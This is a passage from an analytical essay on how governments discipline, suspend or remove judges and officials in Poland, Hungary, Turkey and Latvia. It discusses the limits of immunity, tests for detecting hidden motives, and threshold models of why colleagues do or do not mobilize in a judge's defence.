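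In June 2017 a Turkish court sentenced Akay to seven and a half years in prison and released him pending appeal. Meron had refused to replace him on the Rwandan case because he thought a government should not be able to change a panel by arresting one of its members. He was right in principle, but Ngirabatware's request had to wait while Akay was in prison. When Akay's term ended in 2018, the UN Secretary-General did not reappoint him.

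The Turkish courts held that his immunity did not extend to an offence unconnected with his UN work. In April 2024, more than seven years after his arrest, the ECtHR rejected that reading. It found his detention and the search of his home unlawful, because his immunity protected him even when he worked from home in Turkey.

### Ilmārs Rimšēvičs

Latvia's anti-corruption bureau detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the central bank, in February 2018. It released him within days but barred him from his duties. He also helped set euro-area interest rates at the European Central Bank (ECB), so the ban kept him out of those decisions too. That July, the president of the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Latvia to let him name a substitute to attend ECB meetings.

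Rimšēvičs and the ECB both challenged the ban. Latvia argued that the EU's limits on dismissing governors did not apply because the ban was temporary. In February 2019 the CJEU rejected that argument, since a government could otherwise get round the limits with a series of temporary bans. Without deciding whether Rimšēvičs was guilty, it found that Latvia had not shown sufficient indications of serious misconduct, and annulled the ban. When a state has broken EU law, the CJEU usually declares the breach and leaves the state to correct it, but here it cancelled the national decision itself. Rimšēvičs returned to work and served until his term ended that December.

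This ruling protected his tenure, not his immunity. The CJEU addressed immunity in a second ruling in November 2021, after the Latvian court trying Rimšēvičs asked for guidance. It held that a governor has immunity for acts performed on the ECB's behalf, and keeps it after leaving office, but that fraud, corruption and money laundering are not such acts. Immunity also does not stop the police from investigating and collecting evidence.

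The trial therefore went ahead. Prosecutors said a shareholder of the Latvian bank Trasta komercbanka had paid for Rimšēvičs's holiday in Kamchatka in 2010 in exchange for help with the financial regulator. They said Rimšēvičs asked for €500,000 for more help in 2012 and received half of it, because he could not deliver everything the bankers wanted. According to LA.LV's *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča un būvuzņēmēja*, the case began when two representatives of the bank went to the authorities, who then exempted them from prosecution.

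A court convicted Rimšēvičs on 20 December 2023. Central Banking's *Latvian ex-governor Rimšēvičs sentenced to six years in prison* reports that, besides the six-year prison term, the court banned him from public office for five years and confiscated money and property. His successor, Mārtiņš Kazaks, called the case a major blow to the reputation of the central bank and the country, according to Baltic News' *Rimsevics case was a major reputational blow for central bank and Latvia*. The Riga Regional Court upheld the sentence on 1 September 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026).

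Rimšēvičs denies the charges and said after the ruling that he would appeal again, so the conviction may not be final. He told reporters that investigators had extracted statements from two detained witnesses, who later said they had never bribed him. He also asked why Latvia had not given the CJEU the evidence that its own courts found sufficient, according to nra.lv's *Arī otrās instances tiesa lemj, ka Rimšēvicam un Martinsonam jāsēž cietumā* (2026). The first court asked the police to investigate a former board member of the bank for lying at the trial, so it apparently did not believe one of the witnesses' retractions.

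If the conviction stands, EU law put a man who had taken bribes back in charge of a central bank for about ten months. That is a real harm, and it would have been greater if his term had run longer. But the protection did not stop the investigation or the trial, and Latvia could probably have kept him out of office by producing better evidence in 2019. Prosecutors may have had good reasons for keeping witness statements secret at that stage, so a court that reviews a suspension needs a way to read such evidence in confidence.

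Latvia obeyed the CJEU, but Turkey ignored the UN court, even though Akay's immunity was broader on paper. EU membership gives a government many reasons to comply with an unwelcome judgment, whereas the UN court could only complain to the Security Council.

### How much immunity officeholders need

The main argument for narrow immunity is that some officials take bribes, and their trials should not depend on their colleagues' permission. The Venice Commission took this view in its 2010 report on judicial independence, recommending that judges have only functional immunity, with an exception for intentional crimes such as bribery. The Consultative Council of European Judges, a Council of Europe body, had concluded in 2002 that judges should not face criminal charges for unintentional failings in their work.

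These standards would have ended Wróbel's case at once, because prosecutors never alleged that he had left P.F. in prison on purpose. They would have protected Iwulski unless prosecutors could show that he had knowingly misapplied the law. This exception can be useful. German courts, for example, convicted some former East German judges of deliberately perverting justice. Functional immunity would not have protected Morawiec, however, because she was accused of bribery. A government that wants to prosecute a judge can look for a charge that immunity does not cover, and one unreliable witness may be enough to start a case.

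Inviolability is meant to reduce that risk by requiring someone to check the evidence first. In a 2014 report on members of parliament, the Venice Commission concluded that well-functioning democracies can do without it, but that it may still be needed where politicians can misuse prosecutions. That conclusion fits the economic models in which immunity helps honest officials most when courts are bad. The Commission wanted the body deciding whether to lift immunity to check that the request rests on sincere, serious and fair grounds.

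A country with politically controlled prosecutors may well have a politically controlled body ruling on their requests to lift immunity. Broad immunity can then be worse than none, because that body can lift it for the government's critics but not for its allies. Immunity can also obstruct prosecutions after a change of power, when new prosecutors need consent to pursue officials such as Poland's former disciplinary commissioners. It also doesn't help if the courts bypass it, as Turkey's did by using the exception for offenders caught in the act.

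On balance, the cases support narrow immunity for official acts, together with a quick check of the evidence before an arrest or a charge. The people who make that check should not owe their posts to the government whose prosecutors are bringing the case. Tuleya and Morawiec already had very broad protection, so widening it would not have helped them, but having a different court review the prosecutors' requests might have.

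Polish law also suspends a judge automatically when permission is given to charge her with an intentional offence, so prosecutors can remove her from her cases long before they have to prove anything. Whether to allow the charge and whether to suspend the judge should be separate decisions. In the Latvian case the CJEU required evidence for the suspension itself. Under a rule like that, Morawiec could have kept working while she answered the charge, unless prosecutors had shown a court stronger evidence than a witness who kept changing his story.

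## Disciplining officeholders who may have done wrong

Some officials have done what they are accused of, as Latvian courts found in the case of Ilmārs Rimšēvičs. A state that could never suspend or charge a judge could not protect litigants from corrupt ones. But honest authorities have to use the same suspensions, charges and requests to lift immunity that Poland's Disciplinary Chamber used against Igor Tuleya.

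Whether a case is discipline or intimidation depends on the accuser's motive and the procedure, since the officeholder's guilt or innocence doesn't settle the question. Intimidation can target someone who did break a rule, as with Andreas Georgiou, who had skipped his board's vote, and an honest prosecutor can charge an innocent person.

### The hidden-purpose test

Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict rights only for purposes the Convention permits. A state may detain someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime, for example, but not to keep him out of an election. An applicant can invoke Article 18 only together with another right, such as liberty or respect for private life.

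Officials often act for more than one reason. The ECtHR settled how to handle mixed motives in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). Police arrested Vano Merabishvili, a former Georgian prime minister, in 2013, several months after his party lost power. The court held that when a state has both a legitimate purpose and a hidden one, it violates Article 18 only if the hidden purpose is predominant. Judges weigh all the circumstances, including how reprehensible the hidden purpose is.

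The predominant purpose can also change over time. The court accepted that Georgia had arrested Merabishvili mainly to investigate crimes. Seven months later, officers secretly took him from his cell at night, and the chief prosecutor pressed him for information about an earlier prime minister's death and the former president's bank accounts. The judges found, by nine votes to eight, that obtaining this information had become the main purpose of his detention.

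In some earlier cases the ECtHR required direct proof of bad faith, which governments rarely leave. In *Merabishvili*, the court applied its usual standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, but accepted that strong, clear and consistent inferences could meet it. Judges can therefore infer bad faith from timing, political context, observers' reports and a government's failure to explain itself.

Paweł Juszczyszyn, suspended in Poland after he asked for the judicial council's support lists, met this standard in October 2022. The court considered the measures against him together with the wider changes to the courts. It concluded that the predominant purpose of the measures was to punish him and deter him from checking whether judges appointed through the remade council were lawfully judges. The motive was relatively easy to infer because the accusation was about the judicial order itself. It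 is much harder to infer from a charge of mortgage fraud or bribery.

The test is fair to governments, since a prosecutor with good evidence does not lose a case for disliking the defendant. But courts apply it late. Juszczyszyn had been allowed back to work more than four months before the judgment. The test is also little help when a case is only a week old and colleagues and journalists have to decide whether to believe the accuser.

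### Poland's former disciplinary commissioners

People who once complained of intimidation have been able to discipline those they blame for it since 2023 in Poland and since May 2026 in Hungary. On 24 July 2026 Poland's justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, announced disciplinary proceedings against three judges, Jakub Iwaniec, Rafał Puchalski and Przemysław Radzik. According to Wprost's *Żurek przekazał pilną decyzję. „Niezależność sądów wymaga odpowiedzialności* (2026), the charges include misusing personal data, passing documents to unauthorized people and trying to discredit independent judges. They appear to arise from the harassment affair that came to light in 2019.

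The charges, if true, describe serious misconduct unrelated to anyone's rulings, and if it went unpunished, ministry officials would conclude that they could safely do it again. The delay of about seven years is awkward, but the previous government had little reason to investigate its own allies. The public has seen mostly the minister's summary, so it is too early to judge the evidence.

The second case also involves Radzik, along with his fellow disciplinary commissioners Piotr Schab and Michał Lasota. Żurek's predecessor, Adam Bodnar, dismissed Schab and Radzik as commissioners in April 2025, and Żurek dismissed Lasota that July. All three refused to leave. Prosecutors allege that they continued to pose as commissioners, handled disciplinary cases and used withdrawn seals. They also suspect Radzik of hiding case files. On 9 October 2026 prosecutors asked the Supreme Court to lift the three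 men's immunity, and five days later Żurek barred them from judicial work for up to a month, as Rzeczpospolita reported.

The case for acting against the three men is straightforward. A dismissed police chief who kept giving orders would probably face charges too, and each disciplinary case the men continued to handle caused more trouble for another judge. The ministry added that their removal was temporary, was meant to protect the court's standing, and did not decide their guilt.

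The men have a better defence than their history might suggest. They were serving fixed terms, and they argue that the law on the courts doesn't let a minister cut those terms short. If they are right, they were still commissioners and did not impersonate anyone. Żurek should recognize the argument, because he won his own case at the ECtHR partly over the early end of his term on the judicial council. His post was different, since judges had elected him to a constitutional body, while a minister had appointed the commissioners. Still, prosecutors are treating one side's position in an unresolved legal dispute as a crime, much as Turkey's Court of Cassation did when it filed a complaint over the Atalay ruling.

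Żurek also has too many roles in the case. He is both minister and prosecutor general, and the request he cited as grounds for the removal came from the prosecution service he heads. He also has a personal quarrel with Schab. Gruszczyńska's *Już wiadomo, co dalej z immunitetem Piotra Schaba. Sąd Najwyższy podjął decyzję* (2026) reports that on 7 July the Supreme Court refused to lift Schab's immunity over an alleged defamation of Żurek at a press conference in 2022. *Porażka Żurka. Przegrał w Sądzie Najwyższym* (2026), in the conservative weekly Do Rzeczy, reports that Żurek himself had asked for it to be lifted. A minister with that history should probably have left the October decision to the president of the men's own court, who has the same power.

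*Kolejne szykany Żurka wobec sędziów. ″Represje zamiast prawa″* (2026), published by the pro-Law and Justice outlet Niezalezna.pl, objected that Żurek had forgotten he is a minister, not a judge. This is a sound objection to the power itself, which Zbigniew Ziobro also had.

### Dagmara Pawełczyk-Woicka

Nine days after Żurek removed the three men from work, he announced a disciplinary case against a judge, Dagmara Pawełczyk-Woicka, for allegedly misusing the same power. As president of a Kraków court, she had barred Maciej Ferek from work for a month in October 2021. A deputy commissioner in Kraków now accuses her of doing so without any factual basis and in obvious breach of the law.

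The power covers judges caught committing an intentional crime and conduct so serious that the court's dignity or essential interests of the service require immediate removal. Żurek cited those interests in October.

Pawełczyk-Woicka calls the case absurd. Ferek had refused to make a final judgment enforceable because one of the judges who issued it owed his promotion to the remade council, so the winning litigant could not collect. She told the Polish Press Agency that the law then prescribed the harshest penalties for such rulings and that it was her duty to remove him. She added that a disciplinary court could have reversed her order but suspended him instead. Rzeczpospolita notes that the Supreme Court's new chamber overturned both her order and the suspension in March 2023.

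Her argument deserves more sympathy than it is likely to get, because she applied a Polish statute that was in force. But the CJEU had ordered Poland three months earlier to stop applying those provisions, and a court president could be expected to know that. She also used the power to punish Ferek for a ruling, whereas its use against the three commissioners is based on accusations about what they did outside the courtroom. The case against her would look better if the commissioner also checked how other court presidents had used the power, including those not associated with the former government.

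### Finding a tribunal that both sides accept

The Chamber of Professional Liability must decide whether to lift the three commissioners' immunity. Żurek says it is not an independent court, because some of its members owe their appointments to the remade council, and he wants prosecutors to ask for those members to be excluded. He may be right about the appointments, but the accused can answer that the minister is choosing their judges, and any ruling will look illegitimate to one side.

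A dispute arose over Poland's Constitutional Tribunal in November 2026 after Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, the judge now running it, barred its president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and another judge, Bartłomiej Sochański, from their duties for a month. naTemat's *2 orzeczenia w 96 godzin. Sąd Najwyższy pękł w sprawie Święczkowskiego* reports that one Supreme Court panel ruled on a Friday that the Court had no right to interfere in the Tribunal's affairs. The following Tuesday, the Chamber of Professional Liability overturned the removals. Two Supreme Court judges then disagreed publicly about whether anyone had to obey that decision, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Święczkowski wróci na stanowisko prezesa TK?* (2026).

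On 18 November the Tribunal's own judges lifted both men's immunity but refused to let prosecutors arrest Święczkowski, as Rzeczpospolita's *Już wszystko wiadomo. Zgromadzenie Ogólne TK zdecydowało o losie Święczkowskiego* (2026) reported. The refusal suggests the judges did not simply approve everything prosecutors wanted. The Tribunal later announced that the two men could not appeal, according to Rzeczpospolita's *TK* (2026).

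Ordinary offences cause less difficulty. On 20 October the Chamber's president, Maria Szczepaniec, lifted Iwaniec's immunity over a suspected drunk-driving collision in 2025, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sąd Najwyższy uchylił immunitet sędziemu Iwańcowi. Podejrzenie spowodowania kolizji w tle* (2026). Szczepaniec defends parts of the 2017 reforms and has no obvious reason to help Żurek, so her decision makes the accusation much easier to trust.

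The ministry's bill on judicial discipline would not solve the problem. The expert commission that objected to the minister's seconded judges proposed a disciplinary court of judges from all three levels of the ordinary courts. Assemblies of judges would elect them, and each would need at least eight years' experience. Appeals would go to the Supreme Court's criminal chamber, because the commission does not regard the Chamber of Professional Liability as a lawful court either. Rzeczpospolita reports that the commission would at most make it optional to include a seconded judge on a panel. The commission's proposal would end the minister's influence over the panels, though Law and Justice would presumably say that it returns discipline to the closed profession the party complained about.

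### Tamás Sulyok and Péter Polt

Péter Magyar said during Hungary's 2026 election campaign that he wanted to remove President Tamás Sulyok, the prosecutor general, all fifteen members of the Constitutional Court, the two most senior court leaders, and the heads of the audit office, the competition authority and the media authority (Diószegi-Horváth, 2026). After winning, he gave them until 31 May to resign, but none had done so by then.

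The prosecutor general, Gábor Bálint Nagy, left in July. Euronews links his departure to complaints of political bias from lawyers for detained Ukrainian cash couriers, and to pressure from Magyar. He may have deserved to go, but a public deadline from a prime minister whose party can amend the constitution is a threat. It also leads to a resignation rather than a dismissal, so a court has no decision to review.

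On 13 July parliament adopted the constitutional amendment that removed Sulyok. Magyar's main complaint was that Sulyok had failed to stand in the way of Orbán's antidemocratic measures. The amendment cites a "serious loss of confidence" in him, according to The Straits Times' *Hungary's Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026).

Hungary already had a way to remove a president who broke the law. According to Sándor Palace's *Questions adressed to the Venice Commission* (2026), a document from the president's office, a fifth of parliament's members can propose impeachment and two-thirds can start it by secret ballot. The Constitutional Court then decides whether the president intentionally broke the law or committed a crime. Magyar had the votes to start this procedure, but it would have been hard to show that neglecting to oppose Orbán met either ground.

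Supporters of the removal argue that Orbán's majority had filled the posts whose holders could block any repair of the system, and that following that majority's rules to the letter would protect what it had done. Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026) defends the amendment as an exceptional and temporary measure, citing Sulyok's apparent partiality. Impeachment also had to go through a court whose own members Magyar had told to resign. Daily News Hungary reported that when Sulyok asked that court to interpret the constitution, seven of its fifteen judges withdrew, leaving it two short of the ten it needed to hear the case.

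Sulyok objected that such amendments settle individual cases instead of making general rules, as The European Conservative's *Hungarian President Turns to Constitutional Court Over Attempts To Remove Him* reported. He signed the amendment on the last day allowed and called it proof that those in power had trampled on the rule of law. Orbán wrote that if this could happen to the president, "tomorrow no one will be safe", according to ABC News' *Hungary’s president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026). Orbán is poorly placed to object, since his own party had ended András Baka's term as chief justice in much the same way, but he is right that a majority that can remove one named person by constitutional amendment can remove another.

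The same amendment restored an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended four judges' terms on 1 September, according to ConstitutionNet's *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*. One of the four was the court's president, Péter Polt. According to The European Conservative, he had argued in a legal study that judges should not be removed because of their decisions or a change of majority.

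An age limit at least applies to everyone, and this one revived an older rule. But a general rule can still be aimed at particular people, as when Fidesz lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges to 62. Applying the limit only to future appointees would have removed most of the suspicion that it was aimed at Polt, but it would also have left him in charge.

The Hungarian government had promised not to repeat the unlawful removal of Baka. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The removal of high public office holders* (2026) called that promise necessary but far from simple to keep. Jakub Jaraczewski of Democracy Reporting International supported the removals more reluctantly. A summary of Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, describes them as "perilous but necessary."

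### The president of the Kúria

The draft amendment would instead let judges recall András Varga Zs., who heads Hungary's supreme court, and György Senyei, who runs the court administration. Magyar had said that two-thirds of judges would have to support a recall.

Many judges disliked the idea. One told the news site 24.hu that perhaps nobody was more hated among judges than Varga, but that two-thirds of them would still never join a recall. Another feared what the two leaders might do to the organizers if a recall failed. The judges' association Res Iudicata accepted that judges should have a say, but only for future leaders and with proper safeguards. It objected that judges would have to make a partly political decision in parliament's place while staying out of politics. Judges would be taking the risk even though the government had enough votes to act alone.

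Some judges did take a risk in December, when the six members of the National Judicial Council turned to President Baka. They acted as individual judges, though the council had criticized Varga's handling of appointments the same day. *Már tanácselnökké kinevezése másnapján lemondott Varga Zs. András egyik bizalmasa a Kúrián* (Haász, 2026) reports that Amnesty International complained in November that Varga had twice unlawfully appointed court leaders. He made a third appointment on 10 November, but the judge stepped down a day later amid protests inside the court. Haász also reports that Varga told his deputy to resign over the affair.

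The Kúria replied that the council had exceeded its powers and ignored even the minimum requirements of a fair procedure (Mohos, 2026). Varga has called an extraordinary session of all the Kúria's judges for 9 December and asked them to come in their robes (Haász, 2026, *Rendkívüli teljes kúriai ülést hívott össze Varga Zs. András*). As of 5 December, Baka had not announced a decision.

This case is stronger than the one against Sulyok, because the critics point to particular appointments and use a removal procedure that already existed. The resignations also suggest that something was wrong with the appointments. But "unfit" is a vague standard, and the people who would decide are not neutral. Only Baka can propose removal, and Varga heads the successor of the court from which Orbán's majority removed Baka. Parliament would then vote, and the prime minister has already called Varga Orbán's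 "janissary." Baka could reduce the problem by asking judges outside the dispute to examine the appointments and publish their findings before he decides whether to propose removal.

### Seven marks of a fair procedure

Motives are hard to prove, but an outsider can check most of the following within days. Each is meant to address something that went wrong in an earlier case.

1. The accusation describes a specific act. Prosecutors never specified which of the information Tuleya revealed was secret.
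2. A clear rule prohibited the act when it happened, unlike the vague duty of dignity in Juszczyszyn's case.
3. The people who decide do not owe their posts to the accuser and have no personal stake.
4. The officeholder sees the evidence and can answer it before the decision, or within days if the matter is urgent. Even Lisa Cook's limited right to reply delayed her removal.
5. Others who did the same thing face the same treatment, including the government's friends.
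6. The officeholder keeps full pay during a suspension.
7. A different court can reverse the decision soon enough to matter.

The table applies them to one case from each of four governments. In Baka's case, from 2011, parliament also set a condition for the new post that he could not meet.

| | Ferek (Law and Justice) | The three commissioners (Tusk) | Baka (Orbán) | Sulyok (Magyar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
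| Specific act | Yes, but the acts were rulings | Yes | No | No, a general failure to oppose Orbán |
| Prior rule | Yes, but the CJEU had ordered Poland not to apply it | Disputed, since it depends on whether their dismissals were valid | No | No, parliament did not use the impeachment rule |
| Neutral decision-maker | No | No for the removal, disputed for immunity | No | No |
| Notice and hearing | No | Only after the removal | No | Public warnings, but no hearing |
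| Equal treatment | Doubtful | Unknown | No | No, the clause concerned him alone |
| Pay during suspension | Halved | Cut only if the Chamber suspends them | No suspension | No suspension |
| Appeal | Succeeded after 16 months | The removal lapses within a month | None | None before he left |

By these criteria, Sulyok's removal looks much like Baka's. The strongest objection is that a president is a political figure and not a judge, so parliament may reasonably take confidence in him into account. Sulyok also had months of warning, and voters had heard Magyar's plan before they gave him his majority. These differences are real and bear on whether Sulyok should have left office, but they don't show that anyone tested the case against him.

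The commissioners' case does better, mainly because it concerns particular acts and the removal was short. Its weaknesses could also be fixed if a court first ruled on whether the dismissals were valid and a prosecutor who does not answer to Żurek handled the rest.

A determined government could satisfy most of these marks on paper, as the White House has tried to do with its committee on Cook. A neutral decision-maker is the hardest to fake, but also the hardest to provide after an earlier government has filled the courts with its own appointees. Poland's new authorities therefore keep having to choose between waiting for a tribunal that both sides accept, while people they consider dangerous stay in office, and acting now through one that the accused have good reason to distrust.

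## Support from colleagues

A suspended judge may wait years for a neutral tribunal to hear her case, but her colleagues can respond the same day. Her court president can decline to enforce the suspension, and other judges can treat it as void. They can protest together, hire lawyers, replace her lost pay and turn down her post. They can also keep ruling as she did, so that the government gains nothing by removing her.

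Suppose a court assigns cases at random among ten judges, eight of whom would rule against the government on some question. Removing one of the eight lowers the chance of a ruling against the government only from 80 percent to 78 percent. This protection disappears if a court president can choose who hears the case, because the case can then go to one of the other two judges.

### Iustitia and Themis

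Poland's judges already had organizations when the pressure began. Iustitia dates from 1990 and has 32 branches, according to Gyöngyi's *The Role of Judicial Associations in Resisting Rule of Law Backsliding*. One of its teams monitors disciplinary cases, and the association helps judges who face charges. It has also submitted supporting briefs in several cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Themis, another judges' association, has similar aims. The founding documents of both name judicial independence as a main purpose, so both could spend most of their time and money on it.

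The associations first had to persuade their own members, which Gyöngyi says took several years. Many judges had learned that they must be apolitical and that only a court's spokesperson should talk to the public.

On 11 January 2020, judges from Poland and other European countries marched through Warsaw in their robes to protest the muzzle law, in what became known as the March of a Thousand Robes. The law took effect five weeks later, but the march showed each judge how many others objected.

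When the Disciplinary Chamber lifted Józef Iwulski's immunity in July 2021, 74 Supreme Court judges refused to recognize the decision. Judges for Judges, a Dutch foundation, published their statement in English. The judges reasoned that the constitution lets only an independent court lift a judge's immunity and that the Chamber was not a court, so nobody had yet lawfully decided the prosecutors' request. They did not comment on the old conviction behind the charge, but Iustitia called it a pretext for removing Iwulski. Iustitia also named the three Chamber members who had lifted his immunity, including Adam Roch, who had earlier protected Igor Tuleya from arrest.

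Such a statement has a practical effect only if the court's president acts on it, and several court presidents sided with the Chamber or acted before it did. Piotr Schab, Maciej Nawacki and Dagmara Pawełczyk-Woicka, who kept Tuleya, Paweł Juszczyszyn and Maciej Ferek from work, were all judges themselves. A small panel and one cooperative court president are enough to suspend a judge, far fewer people than the hundreds needed for a convincing protest.

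Refusing posts has the same weakness. *Explaining judges' opposition when judicial independence is undermined* (Puleo and Coman, 2023) treats the boycott of the 2017 elections to the remade judicial council as a test of the judges' unity. One judge told Puleo and Coman that only 90 of about 10,000 judges had applied. But the council had just fifteen seats for judges, so 90 applicants were more than enough. About 2,000 judges later accepted appointments through the council.

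Colleagues could make up lost pay more easily in Poland than in Turkey. If the six Polish judges whom the Chamber suspended over their rulings had all lost half their pay at once, replacing it would have cost three salaries a month. Iustitia's 3,500 members could have covered that with less than a tenth of one percent of their pay. In Turkey, the judges and prosecutors who kept their posts after 2016 would have had to give up roughly 40 percent of their salaries to support the 4,424 who were dismissed. Few people would give that much even if it were safe, and prosecutors were asking suspects about their donations.

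### The Turkish Constitutional Court dismisses two members

Alparslan Altan and Erdal Tercan were the two Constitutional Court judges arrested after the coup attempt. On 4 August 2016, while they were in prison, their fifteen colleagues voted unanimously to dismiss them and bar them from the profession.

The court used a power that the government had created twelve days earlier by emergency decree. Under the ordinary rules, the court could at most invite a member to withdraw. That took a two-thirds vote, and the member could ask for a review. Under the decree, an absolute majority could dismiss a member permanently. *Firing Bench-mates* (2017), a case note on the decision, argues that the decree was itself unconstitutional, because only the constitution can give the court new duties.

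The court gave Altan and Tercan five days to reply in writing, and both denied everything. It refused their requests to respond again once they had seen specific evidence and to have their witnesses heard.

Much of the decision is about Fethullah Gülen's movement and the coup attempt, with little about the two men. The court reasoned that the decree did not require membership in a terrorist group, and that a "connection" was enough. It added that the connection did not have to be legally certain and that no evidence was needed, because the decree relied on the "conviction" of a majority of the members. The fifteen judges said they had formed such a conviction over time, partly from information circulating among people who knew the two men.

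Colleagues can sometimes see things that outsiders miss, and prosecutors did later assemble some evidence against Altan. But the court had time to wait for that evidence, because both men were already in prison and could not have heard any cases.

It is hard to tell whether the fifteen were convinced or afraid. A lone dissenter could not have saved the two men and might have looked like another member of the movement. *Firing Bench-mates* also points out that the judges had no legal way to challenge a future decree dismissing all of them.

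The decision hurt many people outside the court. Over the next nine months, the judicial council dismissed judges and prosecutors in eight batches. Each time, it quoted 28 paragraphs of the Constitutional Court's reasoning in full and gave no individual reasons. Other public bodies cited the decision too. People dismissed this way could eventually complain to the Constitutional Court, but they would be asking it to reject an argument it had used itself.

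By then the government had also used the same emergency decree to close YARSAV, the organization best placed to coordinate a response. YARSAV, an association of judges and prosecutors, had often criticized the government's influence over the courts. Police detained its president, Murat Arslan, that October, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

### The threshold model

Judges who privately agree with a suspended colleague may still not support her, because each is waiting for others to act first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes this by giving each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before joining them seems worth the risk.

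Suppose five judges are considering signing a public letter in support of a suspended colleague. Their thresholds, meaning the number of others who must sign before they will, are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first judge signs without waiting for anyone, the second signs after seeing the first name, and so on until all five have signed.

Now suppose the second judge has just applied for a promotion, and her threshold rises from 1 to 2. The first judge still signs, but nobody is willing to sign second, so the letter goes out with one name. A newspaper would probably describe one troublemaker and four loyal judges, although the only change is that one judge has become slightly more cautious.

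The same calculation works for a group of any size. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below x, and a share r has already acted, then a share F(r) will have acted after the next round. The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter uses a crowd of 100 people, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. Everyone joins in, but if someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, only one person acts.

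A government can therefore do better by concentrating on the few people who would act early than by trying to frighten everybody. This may help explain why leaders of the Polish associations, such as Beata Morawiec and Krystian Markiewicz, attracted so much attention.

The way an organizer collects signatures also affects how many judges sign. If the organizer promises the five judges after the change, with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, to publish the letter only if all five sign, each judge knows that her name will appear with four others or not at all. Four others are enough for every judge, so all five can sign without any of them becoming braver. But any one of them can also block the letter, so an organizer with hundreds of judges would set a lower minimum. Judges also have to trust the organizer to keep an unfinished list secret, which gives an established association an advantage.

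In July 2026, a proposal to recall the president of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, would have needed signatures from about 1,800 of the country's 2,700 judges. In an interview reported in Népszava's *Nem lelkesednek a bírók* (2026), one judge asked, "What if only five hundred colleagues' names are on the sheet?" He did not expect to be fired, but he thought he would ruin his prospects for life by signing. A list that nobody could read until it had 1,800 names would have removed much of that risk.

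Kuran (1989) adds in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people conceal what they think. In his model, a person weighs the rewards and penalties for what she says in public against the discomfort of saying something she doesn't believe. While the opposition looks small, most people keep quiet, so a widely hated government can seem secure until a minor event sets off a rapid collapse. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran later applied the idea to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. His model suggests that judges' silence is poor evidence that they support the government.

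Both models explain events afterwards better than they predict them, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. The five-judge example also exaggerates how fragile joint action is. Macy and Evtushenko found in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes these chain reactions less likely to stall. If each of the four hesitant judges has a 10 percent chance of signing on impulse, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one will, which is enough to bring in the rest.

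### Hungarian judges in 2025 and 2026

Acting together can also provoke retaliation. After Hungarian judges protested the pay deal in late 2024, a post on Verfassungsblog (2025) warned that András Varga Zs., the Kúria's president, might use their outrage to gain control of disciplinary proceedings and silence critics. According to the post, his New Year greetings showed that the threat was real. He does not seem to have succeeded, since he still could not conduct such proceedings himself in November 2025.

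Haász reports that in late 2026 Varga asked his deputy to resign over the disputed appointment of a presiding judge, and that the Kúria's judges united in support of the deputy. The Kúria did not deny the story. A branch leader of the Association of Hungarian Judges described the appointment in a letter to the association's leadership. Someone read the letter out at the National Judicial Council's meeting on 2 December, where six members turned against Varga.

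The information moved quickly from one court to a national body, which is what an association is for. But Viktor Orbán had lost power by then, and the new prime minister wanted Varga gone. Judges who opposed Varga in November 2026 still risked annoying their boss, but the government agreed with them.

### Why Polish judges mobilized

Puleo and Coman describe united opposition among judges in Poland, divided opposition in Romania and passivity in Hungary. To explain the differences, they point to how suddenly the government acted, how hierarchical the courts were and how far judges' politics were from the ruling party's. About 90 percent of their 175 Polish respondents said they had voiced their concern in some way. However, the survey went to members of one association, and people who had protested were probably more likely to answer. No Hungarian judge completed it, so the account of Hungary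 relies on four interviews and earlier research.

The speed of change is a doubtful explanation for why Polish judges mobilized and Hungarian judges showed restraint. Puleo and Coman argue that Poland's abrupt changes provoked judges, while Hungary's gradual ones gave new loyalties time to form. But *Judges as activists*, a study of the Polish mobilization, attributes Hungarian restraint mainly to the very fast adoption of a new constitution and the rapid replacement of staff. Hungary may have changed quickly at first and then more slowly for years, but in that case speed alone predicts very little.

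Prior organization is a more convincing explanation, though having an association is not enough. An association led by people who control judges' careers is badly placed to defend a judge against them. Hungary's main association also dates from 1990 and promises to protect judicial independence. But Gyöngyi recounts that presidents of regional courts were its main representatives in the reform talks of the 1990s, and that the resulting law gave them most of the seats on the body that ran the courts. In 2012 the association declared that Orbán's new laws on the judiciary met the standards of the rule of law. Its later public statements were mostly about salaries, and one judge told Puleo and Coman that it could be "bought" with a pay rise.

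Polish judges also had an older tradition to draw on. Around a third of the country's judges joined the judicial branch of the Solidarity movement in the early 1980s, and some kept publishing calls for reform underground after the government imposed martial law.

Doubts about the merits can divide colleagues. Romania's judges split over a new section to investigate offences by judges and prosecutors. One association considered it a threat to judicial independence, while another said abolishing it would endanger that independence. In Turkey, judges may have honestly wondered whether an arrested colleague had served Gülen's movement. Taking sides was easier in Poland, where many of the charges concerned rulings that anyone could read.

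The size of the penalty must also matter. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure, who have more to lose, to wait for more of their colleagues to strike before joining than tenured teachers would. A Polish judge who supported a suspended colleague risked a disciplinary case, while a Turkish judge who did so in August 2016 risked prison.

Polish judges could also seek outside help by sending questions to the CJEU, and Grabowska-Moroz describes how their associations coordinated these efforts. By contrast, Hungary's early disputes over judges predated the CJEU's 2018 ruling in a case brought by Portuguese judges, which opened the way for direct challenges to attacks on judicial independence.

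These causes are hard to separate because Poland had most of the advantages at once and Turkey had almost none. Organization and the size of the penalty look most important, but three or four countries are too few to be sure. Another reason for caution is that, under the threshold model, two groups of judges with nearly the same courage and opinions can behave very differently.

### Defending a colleague who may be guilty

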